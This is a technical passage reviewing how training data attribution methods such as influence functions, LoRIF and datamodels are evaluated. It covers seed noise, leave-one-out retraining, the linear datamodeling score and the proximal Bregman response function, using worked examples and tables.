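As two paired runs drift apart, ρ falls and the noise in their difference grows. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 comparison of models that had seen different prose passages under the same seed, the paired difference was exactly zero just before the swap. Fifty steps later, its standard deviation across seeds, inferred from their test statistics, was about 0.009 nats for the invented pianist passage and 0.011 for the real drummer passage. By the end of training, it had risen to about 0.022 and 0.069. Detecting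 an effect of a given size would therefore take about 5 times as many seeds at the end of training as at the fifty-step mark for the pianist passage, and about 40 times as many for the drummer passage.

If the pianist passage's true effect at the end of training was the estimated 0.0095 nats, detecting it would take about 40 seeds instead of eight. At 9.8 hours per run, the 80 runs, two per seed, would take one machine about a month.

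Speck and Shepard report that pairing failed more directly for the loss barrier. They measured the barrier between each changed run and its unchanged twin, and compared these barriers for the two passages. The barriers had standard deviations of 0.0161 and 0.0236 across seeds. Their difference had a standard deviation of 0.0277, close to the 0.0286 expected if they were independent. This implies a correlation of only about 0.07, so matching the seeds removed almost none of the noise. Speck and Shepard conclude that a future experiment should use its training runs to test more passages rather than more seeds.

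This is weak evidence about the loss on a query, though. A barrier is already a comparison between two paired runs, so the low correlation shows only that a second round of pairing added little. The correlation is also imprecise. With eight seeds, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7.

### Fifty removals under fifty seeds

The 2026 version of *LoRIF* contains one of the few direct measurements of single removals in a language model. The team kept the cost down by training on only 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the full 232,585. Each sequence is 512 tokens long. The experiment went as follows:

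1. Choose 50 of the 1,024 training sequences at random, before computing any attribution scores.
2. For each of 50 seeds, train GPT-2 once on all 1,024 sequences and once without each chosen sequence.
3. Measure the loss of every model on 487 held-out sequences, which serve as the queries.
4. For each query and each removed sequence, subtract the full-data loss from the loss without the sequence, and average over the 50 seeds.

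Each seed takes 51 runs, one on the full data and one for each of the 50 removals, which makes 2,550 in total. All 50 removal runs share the same full-data run for comparison, so the experiment needs about half as many runs as 2,500 separate pairs would.

To keep paired runs similar, the team gave them the same seed, and therefore the same starting weights and data order. Deleting a sequence left a gap in its batch without shifting later sequences. The team also turned off dropout and used deterministic arithmetic. Each run passed over the data three times in batches of eight, for 384 steps in total. The removed sequence would have appeared in only three of those steps. All 2,550 runs together took about as many steps as 11 runs on the full corpus.

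Using a small dataset matters even more for the signal than for saving compute. The full corpus is 227 times larger. If the effect of removing one sequence shrinks in proportion and the noise stays the same, measuring it equally well on the full corpus would take about 52,000 times as many seeds.

The experiment tested two versions of the influence function. The formula needs a gradient for every training example, and for GPT-2 each gradient has 124 million entries. LoGRA, introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), multiplies each layer's gradient matrix by a random matrix on both sides, leaving a much smaller matrix to store. LoRIF shrinks the gradient less in this step, but then stores each result as the product of two thin matrices. Here, LoGRA's random projection made each layer's gradient 64 times smaller, and LoRIF's made it 16 times smaller.

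The team averaged each method's scores over all 50 full-data models. For each query, they ranked the 50 removed sequences by score and by measured effect, and correlated the two rankings. Averaged over the 487 queries, the rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. The scores therefore partly predict the effects of single removals, even though the team chose the sequences at random rather than for large effects.

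### Reading a correlation of 0.397

A perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1 in this experiment, because the measured effects still contain seed noise. With S and N again as the variances of the expected effects and of the noise, let c be the correlation between a method's scores and the expected effects. If the measurements average over k seeds, the correlation with the measured effects is about

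c · √(S/(S + N/k))

The square root is therefore the highest correlation that a perfect method could expect. K and Søgaard's experiments suggested noise-to-signal ratios N/S anywhere from about 3 for handwritten digits to 250 for letters, though these estimates were very uncertain. The same range would lead to very different conclusions about LoRIF:

| Noise-to-signal ratio N/S | Best possible correlation with 50 seeds | LoRIF's correlation with the expected effects |
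|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 250 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

LoRIF's scores predict the expected effects only moderately well if the ratio was 3, but nearly perfectly if it was 250, in which case almost all of the disagreement is noise.

The team does not report which case applies. They do not give the variation between seeds, the correlation between paired runs or the typical size of an effect, so readers cannot work this out or tell how many of the 24,350 combinations of a removed sequence and a query had a detectable effect. The team could determine all of this from the existing runs. For example, they could average the effects over 25 of the seeds and over the other 25, then correlate the two sets of averages, as K and Søgaard did with their sets of 20 models.

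Only noise that differs from one removal to another can change the ranking within a query. The same full-data losses are subtracted from the results of all 50 removals, so an unusually high full-data loss shifts every measured effect equally. The pairing between the models trained without a sequence therefore matters more for the ranking than their pairing with the full-data model.

The reported confidence intervals are narrow, from 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and from 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, but they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of queries, which the team resampled to calculate them. All 487 queries share the same 50 removals and 2,550 models, so a different choice of sequences or seeds could raise or lower all the correlations together. The comparison between the methods is probably more reliable than either value alone, because both were tested on the same sequences with the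 same noise.

The effect of removing a group of examples is much easier to detect. In a separate experiment on the full corpus, the team removed the 128 highest-scoring sequences for each of ten queries, or about 0.06% of the data per query. With only three seeds, perplexity on the query rose by about 0.9 on average, whichever method had chosen the sequences. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring sequences reduced it by less than 0.1. Both removals shorten training by the same amount, so the difference must come from which sequences were removed. But three seeds and ten queries were not enough to tell which method had chosen the more influential sequences.

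### Random or pre-trained starting weights

*LoRIF* states only that runs with the same seed shared their starting weights, so it is unclear whether the 2,550 runs started from random weights or from a pre-trained GPT-2. The difference matters because pre-trained networks were much less sensitive to small changes in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

Other wording suggests that the models started from random weights. The team describes the GPT-2 models in its main benchmark as trained "from scratch". An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), uses the same phrase for GPT-2 on the same 232,585 sequences. In one place, the LoRIF team calls its GPT-2 "pretrained on the WikiText-103 dataset". But OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on other web pages, so this phrase also suggests that the team trained the model itself.

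The training settings look more like fine-tuning than training from scratch. The team took them from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, where the table of settings does not specify the starting weights. The step size is 0.00003, while Speck and Shepard used up to 0.0006 to train the same size of model from scratch. The optimizer, AdamW, normally moves a weight by at most about one step size at a time, so 384 steps could move it by about 0.012, which is less than the 0.02 standard deviation of GPT-2's usual random starting weights. A model trained from scratch this briefly would probably learn little beyond which words are common.

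The published description does not specify whether the runs started from random or pre-trained weights, and the result means something different in each case. With random starting weights, the experiment measures the effect of single sequences at the very beginning of training, averaged over many different networks. With pre-trained weights, every run would start from the same network, and only the data order would change with the seed, since dropout was off. The noise would probably be smaller and the pairing more effective, but the average would cover only one set of starting weights.

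### Independent seeds on a small network

In the LoRIF experiment, the attribution scores came from models that shared seeds with the retrained ones. Some of the agreement might therefore be specific to those 50 seeds, because influence scores can partly predict what a removal does in one particular run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoided this problem in their leave-one-out experiment on concrete strength by using independent seeds for the full-data networks and the retrained ones.

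Their network had three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 34,000 weights, and trained for 580 steps in batches of 32. Training took so little compute that they could retrain the network hundreds of times for each removal. During training, their unrolled differentiation tracks a vector r that describes how the weights would move if the example z counted slightly less. The vector starts at zero and follows the same recursion as the shift between two paired runs, except that every step whose batch contains z also adds the step size times the gradient of z, divided by the batch size.

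At the end of a run, the predicted change in the network's output on the query is r times the gradient of that output. Adding this change to the actual output gives a prediction for the same run without z. The average of these predictions over many full-data runs is the predicted average output of networks retrained without z.

The correlation rose from near zero for single runs to about 0.9 with hundreds of seeds, as the formula for a noisy comparison predicts. If the predictions were perfect and the noise-to-signal ratio were 70, the correlation would be 0.12 with one seed, 0.35 with 10, 0.65 with 50 and 0.90 with 300. An experimenter who stopped at ten seeds could easily conclude that the method does not work.

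The experiment used a single query and a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how many seeds a language model would need. Independent seeds also require more training runs than necessary if the aim is only to measure the effect, because they give up any noise reduction from pairing.

### Changes in the spread of outputs

Because Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each trained model as a draw from a distribution, they define the influence of z as the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it. They consider three ways to measure that difference. With X as the output of a network trained with z and Y as the output of one trained without it, these are:

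- the mean influence, E(X) − E(Y), which is the expected LOO effect with the sign reversed if the output is the loss
- the variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X), which is positive if removing z makes the outputs vary more
- the Wasserstein influence, which measures how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other

For two equally large sets of outputs, the Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square of the gaps between outputs paired in order, from lowest to highest. Suppose three networks trained with z give outputs of 4, 5 and 6, and three trained without it give 2, 5 and 8. Both sets average 5, so the mean influence is zero. But the gaps are 2, 0 and 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.63. The distance responds to a change in the average or the spread, even if only one of them changes.

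The choice of measure can change which example looks most important. In the paper's small regression task, removing training point 31 scattered the predictions and had the largest Wasserstein influence, but removing point 30 shifted the average prediction the most. Point 31 probably constrained the curve in a region with little other data, so networks trained without it differed more in their predictions there.

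On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find training digits whose removal would make a network's output vary less from seed to seed without changing its average much. Retraining confirmed the prediction. Someone who wants more repeatable models could look for such examples to remove.

They also compared the rankings for 20 random subsets of the training data, each missing a tenth of the examples. The top two subsets by mean influence overlapped with the top two by Wasserstein influence about half the time. The overlap between the top two by mean and by variance was 8% for concrete and 11% for MNIST, close to the 10% expected from unrelated rankings.

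Part of this disagreement may be noise, because changes in variance are hard to measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks for each subset. A variance estimated from 50 normally distributed outputs has a standard error of about 20%. Detecting a 10% change in variance with 80% power would take about 3,500 independent runs with the data and another 3,500 without it. Removing a single example from a large dataset would usually change the variance by much less than 10%.

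The Wasserstein distance is also hard to use for single removals because it is never negative. Noise in it therefore doesn't cancel over repeated experiments, the way it does in differences between averages, which can be positive or negative. Two sets of runs on the same data will almost always be some distance apart, typically at least 0.2σ with 50 independent runs in each set. If σ is 0.05, that is 0.01, or ten times the expected effect of 0.001 in the earlier example. An experimenter would have to compare the measured distance with the distance between two sets of full-data runs before attributing any of it to the missing example.

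## Judging attribution by retraining on random halves of the data

The LoRIF experiment took 2,550 training runs to test attribution scores on 50 single removals. Most researchers now test attribution methods by training models on random subsets of the data, usually halves, and checking whether a method's scores predict which subsets lead to a higher output on a query. Removing half the data changes the model far more than removing one example does, and every run provides some information about all the examples.

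### Predicting the outcome of training

The approach grew out of an attempt to predict the result of training without doing it. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, looked for a simple formula that would give a network's output on a query from nothing more than a list of the examples it trained on. Their linear datamodel for a query is

g(S) = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all examples i in S

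where S is the subset of the data used for training. The weight θᵢ is the amount that example i adds to the predicted output when it is present. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues treat the problem as an ordinary regression:

1. Train a network on a random half of the data.
2. Record its margin on the query, which is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Repeat this many times with new random halves.
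4. Choose the weights that best fit the recorded margins, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
5. Test the predictions on halves that played no part in the fitting.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 small ResNets, each trained on a random half of the training data. Training one network took 17 seconds on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train them all in about a week. All the queries used the same networks.

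Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels by training 100 networks on each new half of the data and averaging the margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so it partly reflects that some images have a high margin whatever the training data. But they found that the linear relationship also held for individual images.

Averaging over 100 networks was important because even a perfect datamodel cannot predict the noise in a single run. Noise also makes the penalty necessary. Weights fitted to 300,000 networks without the penalty predicted worse than weights fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

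Weights fitted to random halves also predicted the effects of removing selected images from the full dataset. For each query, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, such as those with the largest weights or those most similar to the query. The predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a collection of satellite images. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing a set of at most 250 training images was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average.

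The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. Suppose the training data contains five nearly identical images, and any one of them is enough for a network to get the query right. Adding one of them matters only if the other four are missing. This happens in about 66% of random tenths of the data and 6% of random halves, but never when only one image is removed from the full dataset. Ilyas and colleagues likewise suggest that small subsets reveal the influence of larger groups of images.

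### The linear datamodeling score

Fitting datamodels takes hundreds of thousands of runs, but checking someone else's attribution scores takes far fewer. In *TRAK* (2023), Park and colleagues introduced a test for this purpose, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, usually halves.
2. Train R models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on the query.
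3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by these sums and by the average outputs, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The reported LDS is the average over many queries. A perfect method scores 1, and random scores give about 0.

Take six training examples with attribution scores of 4 for A, 1 for B, −3 for C, 0 for D, 2 for E and −1 for F, where a positive score means that the example raises the output. Four random halves might give:

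| Half | Sum of scores | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 5 | 2.1 |
| A, C, E | 3 | 2.4 |
| D, E, F | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, C, F | −3 | 0.9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two halves, so the LDS is 0.8.

Researchers choose very different numbers of subsets and of seeds per subset. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which tests attribution for image generators, uses 64 halves with three seeds each. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library with a benchmark for attribution methods, uses 50 models trained on random halves. Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds each, depending on the task.

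LDS values are often well below 1. Bae and colleagues tested several methods, including their own method, SOURCE, on a small network trained on about 6,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST. SOURCE approximates unrolled differentiation by dividing training into a few segments and using average gradients and curvature for each. With attribution scores from a single trained model, influence functions had an LDS of 0.30 and SOURCE had 0.46. Averaging the scores over ten models raised these values to 0.45 and 0.53.

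A method can be sound in principle and still have a low LDS. Bae and colleagues also tested Feldman and Zhang's estimator, and its LDS was only 0.11 with 512 models. It had to estimate about 6,000 effects per query from 512 noisy outputs.

### Subsets that omit only one example

The LDS is defined for subsets of any size. If each subset contains all the training examples except one, the score measures how well a method's predictions correlate with expected leave-one-out (LOO) effects. Bae and colleagues tested a range of subset sizes, and SOURCE generally did better than the other methods. But when each subset omitted one example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method.

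Bae and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of measuring the effect of a single removal, and an experiment with linear models supports this. They solved linear and logistic regressions exactly, so that seeds had no effect, and computed the LDS of influence functions. The score rose as the subsets omitted fewer examples, and it was high for single removals. Influence functions are approximations that work best for small changes to the data, so they should predict the effect of removing one example better than that of removing half the dataset.

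Deng and colleagues found a similar contrast on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. They retrained a logistic regression and a small neural network 5,000 times each, leaving out a different image each time. For logistic regression, all the attribution methods did better than chance on single removals and on random halves. For the neural network, none worked well on single removals, although several had a positive LDS on random halves.

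However, these results could also arise because attribution methods predict the effects of large groups of examples in neural networks reasonably well but those of single examples poorly. Seed noise is a sufficient explanation only if it is large enough that even a perfect method's predictions would match the measured effects poorly.

### How seed noise lowers the score

Vary and colleagues measured the noise by training on the same halves of the data with many seeds. Their three tasks included QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

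| Task | Model | Random halves | Seeds per half | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 with random starting weights | 300 | 40 | 2,000 |
| QNLI | Pre-trained BERT | 400 | 20 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2 | Pre-trained GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 |

In total, this took 28,000 training runs. For each query, the outputs vary for two reasons. The average output over seeds differs from one half to another, with variance σ_F², and individual runs on the same half differ from that average, with variance σ_ε². The noise-to-signal ratio is

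λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

The median ratio, over queries, of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of half was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the standard deviation due to the seed was therefore about 1.9 times that due to the choice of half.

This noise lowers the LDS of every method, just as it limits the correlation with measured single removals. Averaging over R seeds per half leaves noise with a variance of σ_ε²/R in the outputs. If a method's predictions have correlation ρ with the noise-free averages, their correlation with the measured ones is

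ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the same effect in 1904 for any comparison with a noisy measurement. With the three median values of λ, the share of the noise-free correlation that remains is:

| Seeds per half | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 96% | 91% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| 20 | 92% | 99% | 99% |

A CIFAR-10 evaluation with five seeds would give a perfect method a score of about 0.77, and a measured score of 0.40 would correspond to about 0.52 without noise. Retraining on more halves makes the score more precise but does not remove this bias. Noise lowers the scores of methods tested on the same retrained models by about the same proportion, so their ranking should usually stay the same. But scores from different tasks, or from evaluations with different numbers of seeds, are not directly comparable.

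### Correcting for the noise

Training each half with at least two seeds is enough to estimate the noise and subtract it. Vary and colleagues do this for each query:

1. Compute the variance between seeds within each half, and average it over all halves. This estimates σ_ε².
2. Average the outputs for each half, and compute the variance of these averages across halves.
3. Subtract σ_ε²/R from that variance to estimate σ_F².
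4. Compute the correlation with the method's predictions, using the corrected variance.

For the median CIFAR-10 image, σ_ε² is 3.43 times σ_F², so we can choose units in which σ_F² is 1 and σ_ε² is 3.43. Averaging over two seeds per half reduces the noise variance to about 1.72, which gives the averages a total variance of about 2.72. If the uncorrected correlation is 0.30, the corrected one is 0.30 × √2.72, or about 0.49.

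The correction saves runs because an experimenter no longer has to choose between many seeds and many halves. With plain averaging, more seeds per half reduce the bias but leave fewer halves for the same total number of runs. Vary and colleagues show that even with the best number of seeds per half, the error falls with the cube root of the total number of runs. With the correction, it falls with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many runs with averaging and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two seeds per half had much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds.

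Many published scores use five seeds and include the bias. To compare new results with them, one can estimate λ from two seeds and calculate the score that five would have given. In the experiments, this reached the same accuracy as training with five seeds in 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs.

The seed affects the attribution scores too, because most methods compute them from a trained model. Averaging the scores over E models reduces this noise, and the LDS rises predictably as E grows. Vary and colleagues could usually forecast the LDS of a large set of models from two of them, with an error of at most 0.008.

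Using few halves also biases the rank correlation toward zero. With normally distributed data and a true rank correlation of 0.38, an evaluation with ten halves would give about 0.35 on average. Averaging over queries does not remove the bias because it is in the same direction for each query. After correcting for it on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues needed only 32 halves to match the accuracy of the uncorrected calculation with 96.

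### From random halves to single examples

The values of λ also make it possible to estimate how large the seed noise is beside the effect of one example. Assume for the moment that effects add up, so that each example i contributes a fixed amount wᵢ to the average output whenever it is in the training data. Let v be the variance of these effects across the N training examples. An example is in a random half with probability 1/2, and a yes-or-no variable with that probability has variance 1/4. Adding up the contributions of all the examples gives

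σ_F² ≈ N·v/4

The formula uses the variance of the effects because all the halves are the same size. If every example added the same amount to the output, every half would have the same output.

Since λ is σ_ε²/σ_F², it follows that σ_ε²/v ≈ λN/4. Taking √v as the size of a typical single effect, the standard deviation of the seed noise exceeds it by a factor of

√(λN/4)

For CIFAR-10 this is √(3.43 × 50,000/4), or about 207. The last two rows of the table apply the earlier formula for the loss of correlation to a perfect method:

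| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples N | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4,656 |
| Median λ | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Seed noise divided by a typical single effect | 207 | 49 | 21 |
| Highest possible correlation on halves, five seeds | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Highest possible correlation on single removals, five seeds | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Noise of this size is enough to explain the drop that Bae and colleagues found. Their CIFAR-10 evaluation used 20 seeds, which would limit a perfect method to about 0.92 on halves and 0.02 on single removals. Every method failed on single removals, but this is therefore very weak evidence about the methods.

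With independent seeds, detecting a single effect of typical size with 80% power would take about 670,000 pairs of runs for CIFAR-10, 37,000 for QNLI and 7,100 for WikiText-2. Using the same seed for both runs in a pair would reduce these numbers if the two runs stayed close together.

Training on random halves uses runs much more efficiently than removing one image at a time. If 300,000 CIFAR-10 runs with independent seeds were used to measure the effect of removing one image, the standard error would be about 0.76 of a typical effect. Using the same number of runs on random halves, and comparing the networks trained with and without each image, gives a standard error of about 0.86 of a typical effect for all 50,000 images at once. This also suggests why the datamodels needed a penalty, since even with 300,000 networks a typical weight is only slightly larger than its standard error.

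### How far to trust the conversion

The factors of 207, 49 and 21 are rough, and several of the simplifications make the noise look smaller than it is. If effects do not add up, part of σ_F² comes from particular combinations of examples. The average effects of single examples then account for less of the variance, so the noise exceeds them by more than the table shows.

Checks by Vary and colleagues on WikiText-2 suggest that this happens. As they averaged over more seeds, the outputs moved further from a normal distribution and their excess kurtosis grew, indicating heavier tails. Purely additive effects should not produce such tails on random halves, because each example would contribute one of two equally likely amounts, and a sum of many such contributions has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

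The models also trained on only half the data. In the influence-function formula, an example has about twice as much effect in a dataset half the size. If the seed noise stayed the same with the full data, the factors would double to about 410, 97 and 43. But more data might reduce the noise, which would offset some of the increase.

√v can also overstate the typical effect, because a few large effects can dominate a variance. Suppose 500 of the CIFAR-10 images (1%) had effects of equal size on a query and the other 49,500 had none. Each of those 500 effects would be about ten times √v, so the noise would be 21 times as large as each effect, and detecting one would take about 6,700 pairs of runs. Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs are extreme cases of this unevenness.

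The values of λ are medians across queries, so half the queries have a higher ratio. The values also reflect different kinds of randomness, because the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while every GPT-2 run began with the same pre-trained model and the seed controlled only the data order and dropout.

For WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues used the same set of seeds for every half. They subtracted each seed's average output across halves before computing the noise, because an amount that a seed adds to every half cannot change how the halves rank. The factor of 21 therefore leaves out part of the difference between two runs with independent seeds. It is closer to the noise in a paired comparison, where this shared part also cancels. The noise in a paired single removal could be even smaller, because two runs whose data differs by one example may stay closer together than runs on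 different halves.

### Does a good score on halves carry over to single examples?

If effects add up and there is no seed noise, the ordinary correlation between summed scores and outputs across random halves equals the correlation between individual scores and true effects wᵢ across single examples. The covariance between the summed scores and the outputs is about N/4 times the covariance between the individual scores and the true effects. Both variances contain the same factor, so it drops out of the correlation. Summing over 25,000 examples therefore does not make the test less sensitive to errors in individual scores, because the true effects partly cancel at the same rate as the errors.

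A noise-free correlation of 0.5 on halves thus means that the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the single effects. This correlation describes the training set as a whole, and the score of any particular example may still be badly wrong. The LDS also doesn't measure the size or sign of the effects. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking of the halves unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every score, because the sum for each half changes equally. A method could therefore score every harmful example as helpful without lowering its LDS.

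The objection is stronger when the effects of training examples are not additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS measures how useful additive scores are for prediction. Two models of the data can assign the same scores to individual examples but differ in how the examples interact, and evaluating the scores alone cannot distinguish them.

Retraining on random halves can penalise correct leave-one-out (LOO) scores when the data contains duplicates. Removing one copy may have no effect, but the copies can still matter in random subsets. A method that gives both copies a score of zero is then right about single removals, but would do worse on halves than one that gives them a positive score. The two tests have different attribution targets, so this difference would remain even with unlimited seeds.

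The evidence so far on how often such interactions matter in real data is fairly favourable to using halves. Datamodels fitted to halves predicted the effects of removing images from the full CIFAR-10 dataset well, although the smallest removals contained ten images. For single examples, the most direct support comes from LoRIF, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects of removal in GPT-2. The LoRIF paper also reports an LDS, but on a much larger training set, so the two results cannot show how closely success on halves tracks success on single examples.

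## Starting from the trained model instead of retraining

When an experimenter retrains a network without one example, small differences from early in training can grow over thousands of steps. The experimenter can avoid most of those steps by starting from the trained weights and calculating how they would change if the example no longer influenced them. This usually takes less compute and is less noisy than retraining, but it measures something different from the leave-one-out (LOO) effect.

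### Training a little longer without the example

Koh and Liang used a simple version of this idea to check their influence functions on a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. For one misclassified test digit, they took the 100 training digits with the largest predicted influence, removed each in turn, and trained for another 30,000 steps from the finished weights. The correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes comes from these 100 digits, so it may not hold for digits with typical effects.

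The network had also not converged. Another 500,000 steps, each using the whole training set, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Extra steps would therefore have changed its outputs even if Koh and Liang had not removed a training example.

Suppose the model is again a single number θ, fitted to A = 1, B = 2, C = 9, D = 3, E = 4 and F = 5. The best θ is 4, but training stopped early, at 6. If training continues without C, θ falls by 3, to 3. But θ would have fallen by 2 if training had continued on all six examples, so only 1 of the 3 is due to the removal. If training continues without F instead, θ falls by 2.2, and only 0.2 of that is due to the removal.

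If extra training shifts the loss on a query by the same amount whichever example is missing, the shift does not affect the correlation for that query. This may be why Koh and Liang still found a high correlation. But the shift makes the size of each effect wrong, and often the sign too.

### Five differences between the formula and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why influence functions so often disagree with retrained networks. Juhan Bae, the first author, later led the work on SOURCE. The 2022 paper divides the disagreement into five parts:

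- **Warm-start gap.** LOO retraining starts from the original random weights, while the influence function describes a change near the finished weights. A network with many low points in its loss may end up in a different one.
- **Proximity gap.** The Hessian of a network often has no usable inverse, so practitioners add a small number λ, called damping, to its diagonal. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished weights.
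- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, continued training moves the weights for reasons unrelated to the missing example.
- **Linearization error.** The formula assumes that the weights respond to the removal in a straight line.
- **Solver error.** The Hessian is too large to invert exactly, so an iterative algorithm approximates the result.

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence differences "gaps" because they are differences between the answers to different questions. Only linearization and the solver introduce errors in the calculation.

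They measured all five by training each network on the full data and then removing 20 random examples, one at a time. For each removal, they retrained from the same starting weights, with the same batch order for as many epochs as the original run. They also continued training from the finished weights under a series of modified objectives, each adding one more of the formula's assumptions. The size of each part is the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Bae and colleagues report these values, among others:

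| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
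| Two-layer Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The scale depends on the network's outputs, so values can be compared only within a row. In every neural network, the three gaps account for nearly all of the total. Even for the Transformer, a small language model, the two errors make up only about 5% of it.

The warm-start gap probably contains a lot of training noise, because removing an example changes the retrained network from the first epoch. Bae and colleagues did not repeat the retraining with several seeds, so we can't tell this noise apart from a repeatable effect in their results.

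The sizes of these gaps and errors also depend on how the network is trained. In a two-hidden-layer network on MNIST, longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall disagreement. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, because it keeps the weights closer to their trained values. The linearization error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed 10% to 90% of the data instead of one example.

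### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues combined the assumptions behind the three gaps into a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the finished weights, N the number of training examples, and L(z; θ) the loss on the removed example z. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) · Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/N) · L(z; θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second favors a higher loss on z, which cancels z's influence on the trained model. The third keeps the weights close to θₛ.

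Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on example i has moved. If yₛ is the finished model's output, y the new output and Lᵢ the loss as a function of the output, then

Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

Dᵢ is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at yₛ. If the loss is half the squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared distance between y and yₛ. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, minimizing Dᵢ amounts to training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

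Without the second term, θₛ minimizes the objective even if training had not converged. Extra training steps on this objective therefore change the parameters only when the second term cancels an example's influence.

For the one-number model that stopped at 6, with λ = 0, removing C gives a PBRF of 5.4 and removing F gives 6.2. These are the changes in θ under each target:

| Example removed | Retraining to convergence | Continued training from 6, uncorrected | PBRF from 6 |
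|---|---|---|---|
| C = 9 | −1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| F = 5 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +0.2 |

The PBRF removes the effect of extra training, but it can still have the opposite sign to the LOO effect. In an unconverged model, it reflects which way an example was pulling θ when training stopped. When θ is 6, it is above F and F pulls it down, so removing F lets it rise, whereas when θ is 4, it is below F and removing F lets it fall. If training had converged to 4, the PBRF would have given exactly −1 and −0.2.

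Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's predictions with three measured targets on MNIST. These are the correlations across removed examples:

| Network | LOO retraining | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

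Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, such as LeNet, at 0.52. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, and they reject earlier suggestions that the method is inherently fragile.

The good match with the PBRF is partly by construction. Bae and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a common approximation, the Gauss-Newton matrix. With this matrix and damping, the influence function is exactly the linear approximation to the PBRF. The high correlations confirm that this linear approximation is accurate for single removals, but they don't show that the PBRF is the right thing to measure.

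The poor match with LOO retraining is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks. With only 20 removals, unrelated values often have correlations between −0.44 and 0.44. Each removal also had only one retrained network, and seed noise can bring the correlation close to zero even if influence functions predict the expected LOO effect perfectly. The experiment shows that influence functions poorly predict the result of a single retraining, but they may still predict the average over seeds. LoRIF's correlation of 0.397 with effects averaged over 50 seeds suggests that they partly predict this average.

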